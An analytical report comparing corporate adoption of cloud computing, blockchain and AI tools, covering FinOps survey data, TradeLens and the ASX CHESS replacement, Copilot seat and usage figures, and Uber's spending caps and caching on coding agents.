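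Some companies consider returning to their own data centres. In O'Reilly's story, a new chief information officer decides that the cloud is too expensive and wants to go back, until Finn and his colleagues persuade the chief executive to stay. In the FinOps Foundation's 2026 survey, 28% of cost teams that worked with senior executives influenced decisions about whether to use the cloud or a data centre, so some companies were still deciding between the two. AWS's figures roughly limit how much such moves could have mattered, because even at the low point, spending by new and growing customers exceeded everything that AWS lost through departures and cuts by $2.4 billion a quarter.

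### How AI differs from the cloud

Companies have largely put the people who already control cloud costs in charge of AI costs too. In the FinOps Foundation's 2026 survey, 98% of respondents managed AI spending, up from 31% in 2024. Forrester's *Dollars And Sense At FinOps X 2026* (2026) reports that cloud costs had become routine at that year's FinOps conference, where AI costs were the main topic. *FinOps X 2026 Day 1 Keynote* (Nhem, 2026) describes plans for a new foundation to set standards for AI billing.

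AI spending looks much like cloud spending before the cutbacks. Cost managers complained that they couldn't easily compare AI suppliers' pricing or tell which department had run up a charge. *Token Economics* (Storment, 2026) proposes tracking tokens so that a company can connect its bill to results. A technology company told the FinOps Foundation that it was limiting its controls on AI for now to avoid slowing innovation. Other firms have since capped employees' AI spending. If many more do so at once, suppliers should expect a drop in growth like the one at AWS, even if most customers stay.

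Many companies have told their cost teams to pay for AI out of savings elsewhere. This makes AI budgets easier to approve at first, because total technology spending doesn't have to rise. But a company can remove an idle machine only once, and its AI bill continues every month. As the savings run out, executives will have to find new money for AI or limit its growth.

AI customers may also keep finding savings for longer than cloud customers did, because they can cut their bills again whenever a supplier releases a cheaper model that is good enough for a job. To keep a supplier's revenue the same, use has to grow by 11% if the price of AI falls by 10%, and double if the price halves. AI prices have fallen fast enough for this to matter a lot, so AI suppliers may not get the quick recovery in growth that AWS had.

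Switching is often easier too, because a program can send the same text to a different model and receive an answer in the same form. Suppose the company with the $5 million bill spent it on AI, and testing and adjusting a rival's model cost $200,000. With the same 20% saving, it would recover that cost in less than three months instead of four years. A complicated agent would need more testing, and a company that has committed to spending a certain amount with one supplier can't save by leaving early. Still, a business could keep increasing its use of AI and stop paying its original supplier, which was much harder for Capital One.

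Most cloud customers were replacing computers they already needed, whereas many uses of AI are new, and companies managed without them a few years ago. A company could give up these uses fairly easily, unless it no longer employed people to do the work.

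## Corporate blockchain projects, 2015 to 2023

Companies that tried blockchain usually kept their old systems running, so they could stop at almost any time, whereas Capital One can't leave the cloud without finding another way to run its accounts. By 2019, more than half of the executives in a large survey called blockchain one of their company's top five priorities, but far fewer had a working system. Two of the best-known projects ended within two weeks of each other in November 2022.

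### What a shared ledger promised

When a company ships goods abroad, the exporter, the shipping line and the bank each keep their own records, and staff have to resolve any differences. A blockchain, or shared ledger, gives every party a copy of the same record. Software on their computers determines which entries to add and in what order, and each party can detect whether another has altered an old entry. The *2nd Global Enterprise Blockchain Benchmarking Study* (Rauchs, Blandin and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a way for organisations that distrust one another to agree on records without a central authority. Anyone can join the ledger used by the digital currency Bitcoin, but companies mostly built closed versions for known members.

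Rauchs and colleagues also asked people who ran or used such networks why their organisations had adopted blockchain. New products that would bring in revenue were the most common reason, at 69%, and 55% mentioned cost savings. Only 14% chose fear of losing a competitive advantage. Top executives had initiated projects at 46% of the organisations and corporate innovation units at 61%; respondents could name both.

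Consultants encouraged companies' interest in blockchain. Deloitte, which sells blockchain consulting, told companies in *Breaking blockchain open* (2018) that the only real mistake they could make was to do nothing, although it also advised established companies to find a solid use for the technology before adopting it.

### Stated priorities and working systems

Deloitte surveyed executives about blockchain every year from 2018 to 2021. In 2019 and 2020 it asked which statement best described "the relevance of blockchain to your organization or project in the coming 24 months". The strongest option was that blockchain would be critical and among the top five strategic priorities. In 2018 Deloitte had asked how the organisation currently viewed blockchain, so the change in wording may explain some of the rise in the first column.

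| Year | Top-five priority | Already in production | "Blockchain is overhyped" | Planned to invest $5 million or more within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 43% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| 2019 | 53% | 23% | 43% | 40% |
| 2020 | 55% | 39% | 54% | 36% |

Deloitte (2019) reported that the share of companies with blockchain in production, meaning in real use and no longer on trial, had fallen by 11 percentage points in a year. Over the same period, more executives called blockchain a priority. Companies probably didn't shut down a third of their systems in that time. The 2019 survey covered more countries and admitted smaller companies outside the United States, so much of the fall could come from the change in sample.

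By contrast, a survey published in May 2018 by Gartner (2018) found that 1% of chief information officers had adopted blockchain in any form and 8% were experimenting with it or planning to adopt it soon. Another 77% had no interest or no plans to act. The survey covered 3,160 chief information officers in 98 countries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Blockchain Adoption Abysmally Low* (2018).

Deloitte's 34% and Gartner's 1% differ so much partly because Deloitte only surveyed executives who already understood blockchain and knew their company's plans for it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies have a working system, and executives at 90 companies, including those 30, know the technology well. A survey of all 1,000 would find that 3% have a working system, while a survey of only the 90 would find 33%. Deloitte also concentrated on large companies, which could better afford to experiment.

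Rauchs and colleagues searched for live corporate networks, identified 67 by mid-2019, and estimated that there were hundreds worldwide. Deloitte's 23% for that year amounts to about 320 companies in its sample alone. Both figures could be right, because many companies can share one network and some built ledgers for internal use only. Rauchs and colleagues also report that most of the live networks had yet to see extensive use.

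### What investors paid for an announcement

Companies could benefit from blockchain without building anything. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019) studied 8-K filings, which American listed companies use to report important events to investors. They took each of 82 companies' first filing to mention blockchain, Bitcoin or cryptocurrency, and sorted the companies into two groups. "Speculative" companies had no real commitment to the technology or experience with it, and might mention only a vague future plan. "Existing" companies had something more substantial to report, such as a product.

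*Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that shares in speculative companies rose in the seven days around a blockchain announcement but lost most of the gain over the next 30 days. The rise was larger when the price of Bitcoin was climbing. Shares in companies with existing blockchain projects barely moved, possibly because investors already knew about the projects. Speculative companies made up 77% of the companies making announcements during the surge that began in 2017.

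Investors therefore rewarded talk about blockchain, as they had rewarded ".com" names, but this time they changed their minds within weeks. The study covers only 82 companies, most of them presumably trying to profit from the Bitcoin boom, so it offers little evidence about why a large bank or shipping line would start a blockchain project.

### TradeLens

IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced TradeLens, a blockchain platform for shipping, in 2018. According to *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022), it was meant to limit the industry's costly paper trail. Companies handling a container would share its documents and location on the platform instead of sending papers to one another.

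TradeLens needed almost all of those companies to take part. If a shipment passes through five organisations and 80% of organisations have joined, the platform has a complete record of only about a third of shipments (0.8⁵ = 33%), assuming members and non-members mix at random. With 95% membership, it has a complete record of 77%. Customers have to keep their old paperwork for the remaining shipments.

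Maersk also had to persuade its competitors to use TradeLens, the platform it had developed with IBM. ABI Research reports that five of the six largest ocean carriers were using TradeLens by mid-2019. That count probably includes carriers that had agreed to join but were not yet sharing data, because two of Maersk's large rivals, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, connected only in June 2021, according to IBM.

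On 29 November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that TradeLens would go offline by the end of March 2023. The company said the platform worked but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration", and so could not support itself as a business. Maersk did not disclose the cost or say who had failed to collaborate. Rivals may have distrusted a platform connected with Maersk, or it may have saved customers too little to justify its price. Maersk promised to continue digitising its supply chains by other means but named no successor.

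### The Australian stock exchange

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) didn't need to persuade its competitors. Its CHESS system records who owns which shares and settles every trade on the exchange, so brokers would have had to connect to any replacement. In December 2017, ASX announced that it would replace CHESS with a distributed, or shared, ledger supplied by the company Digital Asset. Nadel (2022) reports in *Accenture to review why ASX can’t replace CHESS software* that ASX hoped to cut costs for its customers.

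The project fell behind repeatedly. In March 2022 ASX said it would miss its planned April 2023 launch, and in August it postponed the launch to late 2024 and asked the consulting firm Accenture to review the software. Regulators were already worried, and licence conditions from November 2021 required an independent expert to examine how ASX was checking the new system, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Delay to the ASX CHESS Replacement Project and Independent Review*.

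Accenture found serious problems with the design and doubted that the system could meet ASX's requirements. Its review contained 45 recommendations, according to EY's *Special report on CHESS Program External Review*. FST reports that teams had also worked and reported separately, so they had conflicting views of the project's progress. On 17 November 2022, ASX stopped work to reconsider the design.

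ASX had recorded the software in its accounts as an asset, as companies do with systems they expect to use for years. ASX (2022) wrote off the asset, at a cost of 245 to 255 million Australian dollars before tax. The full cost to the industry was probably higher, because brokers and software suppliers had also been preparing for the new system. The old CHESS was still stable, so trading continued as before. In 2023, for its next attempt to replace CHESS, ASX chose ready-made software from Tata Consultancy Services that did not use a distributed ledger.

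A board could have required everyone at ASX to support the project, and the exchange could have required brokers to connect, but neither could make an unsuitable design work. Spending on a technology can also continue for years after interest in it starts to fall. By June 2019, Gartner (2019) was describing blockchain as sliding towards a "Trough of Disillusionment", its term for the period when interest falls because a technology has disappointed. ASX continued the project for more than three years after that.

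### Why so little of the spending lasted

Many companies had no need for a shared ledger. Rauchs and colleagues classified 77% of the 67 live networks (about 52) as "blockchain memes". These networks used the name and some of the components but did not let independent parties agree on records without a central authority. Only two networks fully allowed this. A single organisation led the governance of 81% of the networks, and in most cases one outside supplier seemed to run all the computers. If everyone trusts one organisation to keep the records, an ordinary database with a login for each partner can serve most of the same purposes.

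Rauchs and colleagues still see some value in the blockchain label, because enthusiasm for blockchain led companies to agree on common data formats that they would otherwise not have discussed. These formats are a benefit, but companies can keep using them after they stop paying for a blockchain.

Networks that did need a shared ledger faced the same difficulty as TradeLens. Their value depended on companies that might prefer not to help a competitor. Direct competitors jointly operated only 19% of the live networks. By contrast, an insurer that uses AI to read claims can benefit even if no other insurer uses it.

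Cancelling a blockchain project also caused little disruption. Deloitte warned in 2018 that companies would probably have to run their existing systems alongside the new ones for some time, which would delay any savings. But a company running both could abandon the new system and carry on with the old one. A ledger mostly exchanges records in the background, so few employees used one directly or would have objected to losing it. AI assistants have more support from staff, some of whom used AI at work without encouragement from their employers.

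### What continued in finance

Financial companies had better reasons to persist, because they spend heavily on reconciling records of payments and trades. They accounted for 43% of the live networks in 2019. One of these, run by JPMorgan, had more than 200 member banks, which used it to speed up compliance checks on international payments. JPMorgan was still running it in 2023 under the name Liink.

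Banks also found a use that did not depend on their rivals joining, since a bank can charge customers for looking after their Bitcoin. Deloitte (2021) surveyed 1,280 executives, including 320 in financial services, and focused on "digital assets", such as cryptocurrencies and shares recorded on a blockchain. Of the financial executives, 47% said that keeping such assets safe for their owners would be a very important role for digital assets in their organisation. At least 70 of the 320, or 22%, worked for companies that already had a blockchain system in production or had made digital assets part of their core business.

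Banks' interest in cryptocurrency is evidence of continued demand, but for a different product. A supplier that had forecast sales of shared ledgers to manufacturers and shipping lines would have gained little from it. Deloitte's change of subject also makes its surveys harder to compare, because the 2021 report gives no overall figure for top-five priorities or systems in production.

### Surveys of intentions as forecasts

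In Deloitte's 2018 survey, 34% of companies had blockchain in production, and another 41% planned to reach that stage within the next calendar year. If they had all succeeded, the share would have been 75% by early 2020. Instead, Deloitte (2020) found 39%, and only 46% among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Deloitte surveyed different companies each time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

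Executives seem to have underestimated how long the work would take. The networks that Rauchs and colleagues studied took a median of 25 months to go from first trial to production, excluding projects that never reached production. In Gartner's 2019 survey of chief information officers, 60% expected some use of blockchain within three years, but only 11% had deployed it or planned to do so soon.

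Some executives also called blockchain a priority despite their doubts. In 2020, 55% of Deloitte's respondents ranked it among their top five priorities and 54% agreed that it was overhyped, so at least 9% said both. They may have thought it useful but oversold. They may also have been reluctant to say in a survey that their company was ignoring a technology its rivals were discussing, which would fit the model of reputational herding.

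A company can call a technology a priority without committing any particular budget to it. Even the planned investments in Deloitte's surveys are weak evidence of spending, because Deloitte did not go back to the same companies to find out what they had spent. The 94% of companies that told BCG they would keep investing in AI after a disappointing year were also stating an intention, so forecasters should discount that figure.

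## AI assistants bought by the seat, 2023 to 2026

The simplest way for a company to obey an AI mandate was to buy every employee an assistant, a program that answers questions, drafts text and summarises documents and meetings. This needed only a contract, often with an existing supplier, whereas a shared blockchain depended on competitors joining. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the best-known assistants, doubled in the first half of 2026, but Microsoft has not published how many of those seats people use or how many customers renew.

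### The easiest way to comply

Microsoft began selling Copilot to large businesses in November 2023, at a list price of $30 per user per month. It works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, so a company did not have to redesign any work before its staff could start. Before anyone had used the product, a chief executive with 10,000 employees could tell the board that a rollout would cost $3.6 million a year at list price. The board could check progress by counting licences. An agent that reads insurance claims might save more money, but it would take longer to build, its running costs would be harder to predict, and only one department would notice it.

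In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) named 14 large Copilot customers. Among them, NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, the accounting firm EY to 400,000 and the bank HSBC to 200,000. Five of the 14 (EY, KPMG, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro) sell advice or technology services. Buying Copilot also lets these five show clients that they use AI, so their seats may be worth paying for even if staff seldom open the product.

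### Software that companies bought but did not deploy

Seat licences make it easy for an assimilation gap to open between purchase and regular use. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, measured such gaps by comparing the cumulative share of firms that had acquired a technology over time with the share that had deployed it. If purchases rise from 20% to 60% of firms over three years while deployment rises from 10% to 20%, the gap widens from 10 to 40 percentage points. Purchase figures alone would then greatly overstate how fast the technology was spreading.

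Fichman and Kemerer applied the method to three technologies for software developers. They found a very large gap for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which automate parts of designing and writing software. The gaps were moderate but significant for relational databases, which store information in linked tables, and for fourth-generation programming languages, which let programmers write shorter code.

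Howard and Rai found the same problem with CASE in an earlier survey, *Promise and problems* (1993). They sent questionnaires to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States and found that companies had bought CASE very widely, but few used it every day. Relational databases also had a gap between purchase and use, but they became a standard part of business computing. Such a gap can therefore mean either that customers will give up on a product or that they need more time.

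Each company also has a gap between the AI assistant seats it has and the seats its employees use. A firm with 10,000 seats could count as having deployed an assistant even if 9,000 of them were idle, so a forecaster has to count active seats as well as firms.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

For two years Microsoft published no sales figures for Copilot. In October 2025 it reported only that its whole family of Copilots and agents, including products for programmers and security staff, had 150 million monthly users, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft first disclosed the number of paid seats in January 2026.

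| Results published | Paid Copilot seats | Added in the quarter | Paid Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | Not given | 450 million |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 5 million | Not given |
| July 2026 | More than 30 million | More than 10 million | Not given |
| October 2026 | Not given | Not given | 470 million |

Paid Copilot seats rose from 3.3% of business Microsoft 365 seats in January to at least 6.4%, if the number has not fallen since July. The January figures come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) and the October figure from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). Some of the other seats belong to shop or hospital staff, who may have little need for an office assistant, so the share among office workers is higher. Even so, most of Microsoft's business customers have not bought Copilot for everyone.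 Foley notes that the count leaves out people who use Copilot Chat, a more basic version, through their ordinary subscription.

At the list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. But Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in April that many customers were paying 20% to 40% less. If every customer received a discount in that range, the total would be between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion.

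Microsoft's usage figures are hard to interpret. In July it reported that customers now took days instead of months to reach "high usage", which it defines as more than 80% of users active in a month. Someone who opens Copilot once a month counts as active, and Microsoft did not say how many customers had reached high usage. It also reported more than 50 billion audited Copilot interactions, but *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) notes that many audited events are automatic, such as when Word generates a summary of a document.

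Microsoft reported in October that daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft gave no starting number, and some of the increase must come from new seats. Use per seat can rarely be calculated, but Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q1 FY 2026* reports that the accounting firm PwC had passed 200,000 seats and 30 million interactions in six months. That is about 150 interactions per seat, or a little more than one per working day. The true rate was higher if PwC added many of those seats late in the period.

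Microsoft also did not give a renewal rate for Copilot with its July results. The quarterly seat increases are net of cancellations, so an increase of 10 million could mean 11 million new seats and 1 million cancelled, or 15 million new and 5 million cancelled.

Changes in how Microsoft sells Copilot will make renewals harder to interpret. In spring 2026 it launched E7, a package that combines Copilot with office software, security products and a system for managing agents. By October, customers had bought millions of E7 seats. A company that wants to drop Copilot from E7 has to change its whole package, so it may keep paying for an assistant that few people use. Microsoft also raised the price of its ordinary office packages in mid-2026, so a larger bill at renewal may reflect only the higher price. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* forecast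 that the increase would bring in about $10 billion.

Microsoft is also adding usage-based charges to the seat fee. It introduced them in July for Cowork, a part of Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks. Millward reports that from 1 December they apply by default to eligible services under Copilot Business, the licence for companies with up to 300 seats, though a customer can set its spending limit to zero. Under a fixed fee, extra use raises Microsoft's computing costs but not its revenue. In July, the company reported that heavier use of Copilot had slightly reduced the profit margin of its office software business.

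### A trial at the Department for Business and Trade

Governments have been more open than companies about how much their staff use Copilot. The British Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 employees a licence from October to December 2024. About 70% had volunteered, and the department picked the other 30% at random from across its teams and grades. Evaluators took usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard and asked licence holders to keep a one-week diary of every task they used Copilot for.

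*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports that 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week and 30% on an average working day. Licence holders averaged 72 actions each over the three months, or 1.14 per working day, which is close to the rate at PwC. At the list price, each action would cost $1.25. The dashboard had no data on individuals, so the evaluators could not tell whether the same people were inactive every week.

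Volunteers probably raised these averages. Of the 300 usable diaries, 18%, or about 54, came from the 300 employees who had received a licence at random. The other 246 or so came from 700 volunteers, who were therefore about twice as likely to return one. Most employees in a company-wide rollout, like those in the random group, haven't asked for a licence. The two groups were equally satisfied in the diaries they returned, but people who never opened Copilot may have been less likely to fill one in.

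Overall, 72% of the respondents were satisfied. They also estimated how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This adjustment made a large difference:

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | Average hours saved, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
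| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five other employees carry out set tasks. The Copilot users summarised reports better and faster, taking under 13 minutes compared with almost 42 for the others. They made slides faster but much less accurately, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. These results are only suggestive because the groups were so small.

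The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings made the department more productive, though they collected little data on this. Some employees used the time for more demanding work, and others for training or a walk at lunchtime. The department left its assessment of value for money out of the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the results justified renewal.

This trial was part of a larger experiment with 20,000 licences in 12 public bodies, described in the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. The Department for Work and Pensions, which also took part, later compared its Copilot users with employees who had no licence. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49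 points higher. The department did not allocate licences at random or measure either group beforehand, so some of the difference may have existed before users got Copilot.

Copilot has improved since 2024, and employees have had more time to learn what it can do, so the trial is a poor guide to usage in late 2026. It is better evidence of what happens in the first three months among licence holders who mostly wanted the product.

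### How use grew at ChatGPT Enterprise customers

A three-month trial can't show whether use grows later. Chatterji and colleagues had the data to study this, because they could follow OpenAI's customers week by week from the date each one adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. They grouped organisations into cohorts by the quarter in which they started. The sevenfold growth in the tokens that ChatGPT produced for them breaks down like this, with the June 2025 total set at 1:

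| Organisations | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted by June 2025 | 1 | About 4 |
| Adopted later | 0 | About 3 |
| Total | 1 | About 7 |

The older customers still accounted for more than half of the total in March 2026. Their output had grown about 17% a month for nine months.

Growth sped up in every cohort at the same time in early 2026. If employees just needed a certain number of months to learn, the older cohorts should have sped up first. Chatterji and colleagues therefore think that something affected all customers at once. It could have been a better model or a new feature, but it could also have been new pressure from management, which the data don't measure. A model that writes longer answers would also raise the number of tokens, even if employees asked no more questions.

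Heavier use does not by itself raise OpenAI's revenue from fixed-fee seats. It makes a company more likely to renew and buy more seats, but the study includes no revenue or renewal figures.

It is also a poor measure of cancellations. An organisation with an active account stays in the data, and a week without use counts as zero, but an organisation that cancels drops out. Suppose that 100 customers each produced 1 million tokens in June 2025 and 30 of them then cancelled. If the other 70 increased their output to 5.7 million each, the total would still have grown fourfold. Chatterji and colleagues describe the older customers as a "consistent cohort", which might mean that they counted only organisations that stayed throughout. In that case, the fourfold growth would leave out every customer that cancelled.

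The data also omit organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between its launch in August 2023 and the end of that year. These customers bought it at the height of the early excitement and were the first to decide whether to renew, so their records would be especially useful here.

In the same study, use appeared to be uneven within companies. Executives sent fewer messages than other active users at the same firm, while trainees and early-career employees sent about eight or nine more a week than average. The people who issue mandates therefore seem to use the product less than the people who receive them. Larger public companies also had fewer active users per employee, perhaps because they leave more licences idle or because they bought licences for a smaller share of their staff.

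### Idle licences or slow learning

This evidence may mean that companies bought licences to satisfy their boards, and that many will cancel once their finance departments check how many are idle. It may instead mean that staff need time to find good uses for an assistant, and that use will grow after a light first year. Low early use, as at the Department for Business and Trade, is consistent with both explanations.

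The growth among older ChatGPT Enterprise customers favours the explanation that companies learn slowly, at least for the customers that stayed. The growth in Copilot seats is weaker evidence, because new mandates could have produced it. Microsoft reported that the number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their office workers rose by nearly 75% in one quarter, but a company can do that before most of its staff have any use for the product.

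Both readings could also be true of the same company. Suppose it has 10,000 seats, and 2,000 employees account for nearly all of the tokens used. If it cancelled 5,000 idle seats, the supplier's revenue from seats would halve, but token use would barely change. Growth in token use is therefore good evidence that some employees find an assistant valuable, but a poor basis for forecasting how many seats their employer will keep.

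Companies may also renew seats that people use only occasionally. If an employee costs $40 an hour, a $30 licence pays for itself by saving 45 minutes of useful work a month, or about two minutes per working day. Many light users could plausibly save that much. Seats that nobody uses save no time, and they are the easiest to cut when the company has usage figures.

### What renewal data would settle

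A supplier could publish a high renewal rate while losing much of its revenue. Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 seats each at $30 a month. At the end of the year, 90 of them renew, but they keep only 700 seats each and negotiate the price down to $24. The supplier has kept 90% of its customers, 63% of its seats and 50% of its revenue.

To tell whether companies bought seats for show or their staff are learning slowly, a supplier would have to publish these figures for each cohort of customers, along with the share of seats in use just before renewal. If companies had bought mainly for show, that share would stay low as a cohort aged, and customers would cut many seats at the first renewal. If staff were learning slowly, it would rise, and customers would keep more of their seats at the second renewal than at the first. The supplier would also need to report companies still under a mandate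 separately from those whose mandate had ended, since a board can insist on renewing unused licences, and to count packages such as E7 separately.

Most Copilot customers have probably not had to decide whether to renew yet. At least half of the seats Microsoft reported in July 2026 were less than seven months old. On annual contracts, those seats first come up for renewal in the first half of 2027.

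## Usage targets for coding agents at Uber and other firms in 2026

A company that pays for AI assistants per user can urge its staff to use them more without paying extra. By 2026, many companies paid for coding agents, programs that write and test software, by the amount they used, so encouraging engineers to use them more immediately raised the bill. Uber spent a full year's AI budget in about four months and then limited what each employee could spend. Its staff's use of agents kept growing, and Uber said its spending levelled off.

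### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

A chatbot answers a question once, but an agent asked to fix a bug searches the company's code, opens files, makes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Each step needs at least one request to the AI model. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent has to resend the task's history each time. Medisetty (2026), a senior engineer at Uber, writes in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that this history includes the whole conversation, background on the project and the results of earlier steps.

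If an employee sends a chatbot 500 tokens and gets 500 back, the exchange costs 0.6 cents at Sonnet 5.5's prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 30 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the history, including 500 that the agent writes. Because the agent rereads the history at every step, it reads 1.47 million tokens in total, and the task costs $3.09, more than 500 times as much as the chat. If the task takes 60 steps, the agent reads 4.74 million tokens, more than three times as many, because the history is longer in the later steps.

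Agents can also start other agents, known as subagents, to do parts of a job. At Uber, a growing share of sessions start automatically, for example when a test fails.

### How Uber used up its budget

Uber introduced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Cursor, a competing product, in December 2025, according to Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026). The company encouraged employees to use such tools as much as possible and ranked its software engineers by their usage on internal leaderboards.

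Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* reports that by April about 95% of Uber's engineers used AI every month, and AI generated nearly 70% of the code they added to the company's systems. Uber's own agent wrote only about 8% of code changes without engineers' help, up from less than 1% a few months earlier, so engineers presumably still directed most of the AI's work.

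Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, told The Information in April that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Reports differ on which budget this was and how long it lasted. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, writes that Uber used up its IT budget in the first quarter. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, refers to the budget for AI coding tools, and Quartz (2026) only to the budget for Claude Code. The narrower descriptions are more plausible, since a company's IT budget covers far more than AI. Tech Newsday quoted Neppalli Naga on 17 April, so the money can't have lasted a full four months.

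The overspending was partly a forecasting error. Willison (2026) points out in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

Changes in pricing made such errors more expensive. Angelo reports that Anthropic moved from a flat fee to usage-based charges. Willison pays Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each under plans for individuals that large companies can no longer buy. He estimates that the same use would cost about $1,000 a month from each at metered prices. A company that moved from a plan like his to metered prices would pay about ten times as much for the same work. InfoQ (2026) reports that Uber's AI costs had risen sixfold since 2024, and that individual developers' costs were reaching $2,000 a month by early 2026.

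### What a leaderboard rewards

Engineers nicknamed the race to use more AI "tokenmaxxing". Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*, defines it as spending ever more on tokens, assuming that more usage automatically means more value.

A leaderboard can encourage more waste than a fixed target because engineers can always move up by using more AI, and they don't pay for it themselves. Employees at the medical-device company could stop padding their query counts once they reached 200 a month, and many did.

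Performance reviews can have the same effect. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an engineer at a financial technology company with about 5,000 people describes colleagues spending $500 a day on Claude Code, or about $10,500 in a month of 21 working days. The company's reviews rated developers on how well they used AI, so "everyone just uses it as much as they can". The engineer thought productivity had risen, but that human checks before release had become the bottleneck. Once that happens, using more tokens to write code mostly increases the amount of code waiting to be checked.

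Medisetty describes a test of how loosely token use is related to results. Uber ran the same database queries in two ways. In the first, the agent submitted each query, checked repeatedly whether it had finished, and loaded the full answer into the model. In the second, the agent wrote a short script that submitted the query, waited for it to finish, and returned only a summary.

| Query | Tokens, step by step | Tokens, with a script |
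|---|---|---|
| A single row | 903 | 402 |
| 20 rows | 1,600 | 457 |
| 50 rows of a very wide table | 1,431,594 | 900 |

An engineer who ran the last query the wasteful way would earn about 1,600 times as much credit on a token leaderboard.

Uber also gave the same model the same question about its data twice. With access to a map of the company's code and data, the agent found the right table in 38 seconds. Without the map, it worked for 20 minutes, started two subagents and gave a wrong answer. These examples show that a ranking by token use can place a failed run above a successful one. Uber chose them to show the value of its own tools, though, so they can't establish how closely token use and output are related in ordinary work.

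### Executives' doubts and the spending cap

In May 2026 Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he found it hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with better products. "That link is not there yet," he said in a podcast interview quoted by Angelo. He acknowledged that Uber might be releasing more than before. According to Quartz, he also said the company would have to start weighing token costs against headcount.

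Uber had trouble finding a measure of results that agents could not inflate. According to DX, a company that measures developer productivity, Uber stopped relying on the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review) because one agent task can generate many of them without doing much for customers. Uber instead began measuring how quickly it delivered new features.

By the start of June, Uber had also capped spending. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that each employee could spend up to $1,500 a month on tokens for each AI coding tool. An employee who reached the limit in Claude Code could therefore continue in Cursor, although some reports describe it as a limit on a person's total spending. Employees could track their spending on an internal dashboard, according to Outlook Business'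 *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

The cap was generous enough that it mainly stopped extreme use, like the $500 a day at the financial technology company. A developer spending $2,000 a month could stay within it by splitting the work between two tools. Willison calculates that an engineer who used two tools to the limit would cost Uber $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for its software engineers in the United States. Uber has a little over 5,000 engineers, according to AAIF's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. If 5,000 of them reached the limit on two tools, the bill would be $180 million a year, or about 5% of Uber's research and development spending at its early 2026 rate.

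### How Uber made agents cheaper to run

Medisetty breaks Uber's bill into six factors:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one exchange between the engineer and the agent, in which the agent may send the model many requests before replying. Uber wanted the first two factors to grow and worked on reducing the others. Because the factors multiply, using 30% fewer tokens per request and 20% fewer requests per turn cuts the bill by 44%.

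Prompt caching lowers the cost of sending the same history repeatedly. The supplier stores text that the model has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal price when the agent sends it again. Storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, and storing it for an hour costs double the normal price. In the 30-step example, five-minute caching cuts the cost of reading from $2.94 to 47 cents if the agent works without a break, and one-hour caching cuts it to 59 cents.

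But if the engineer leaves for ten minutes halfway through, the five-minute copy expires. The agent has to store 48,000 tokens again, which brings the cost to 58 cents, and a second pause makes the one-hour option cheaper. Uber's engineers often left sessions idle for longer than five minutes, so the company switched those sessions to the one-hour option. It kept the five-minute option for subagents, which finish their work quickly.

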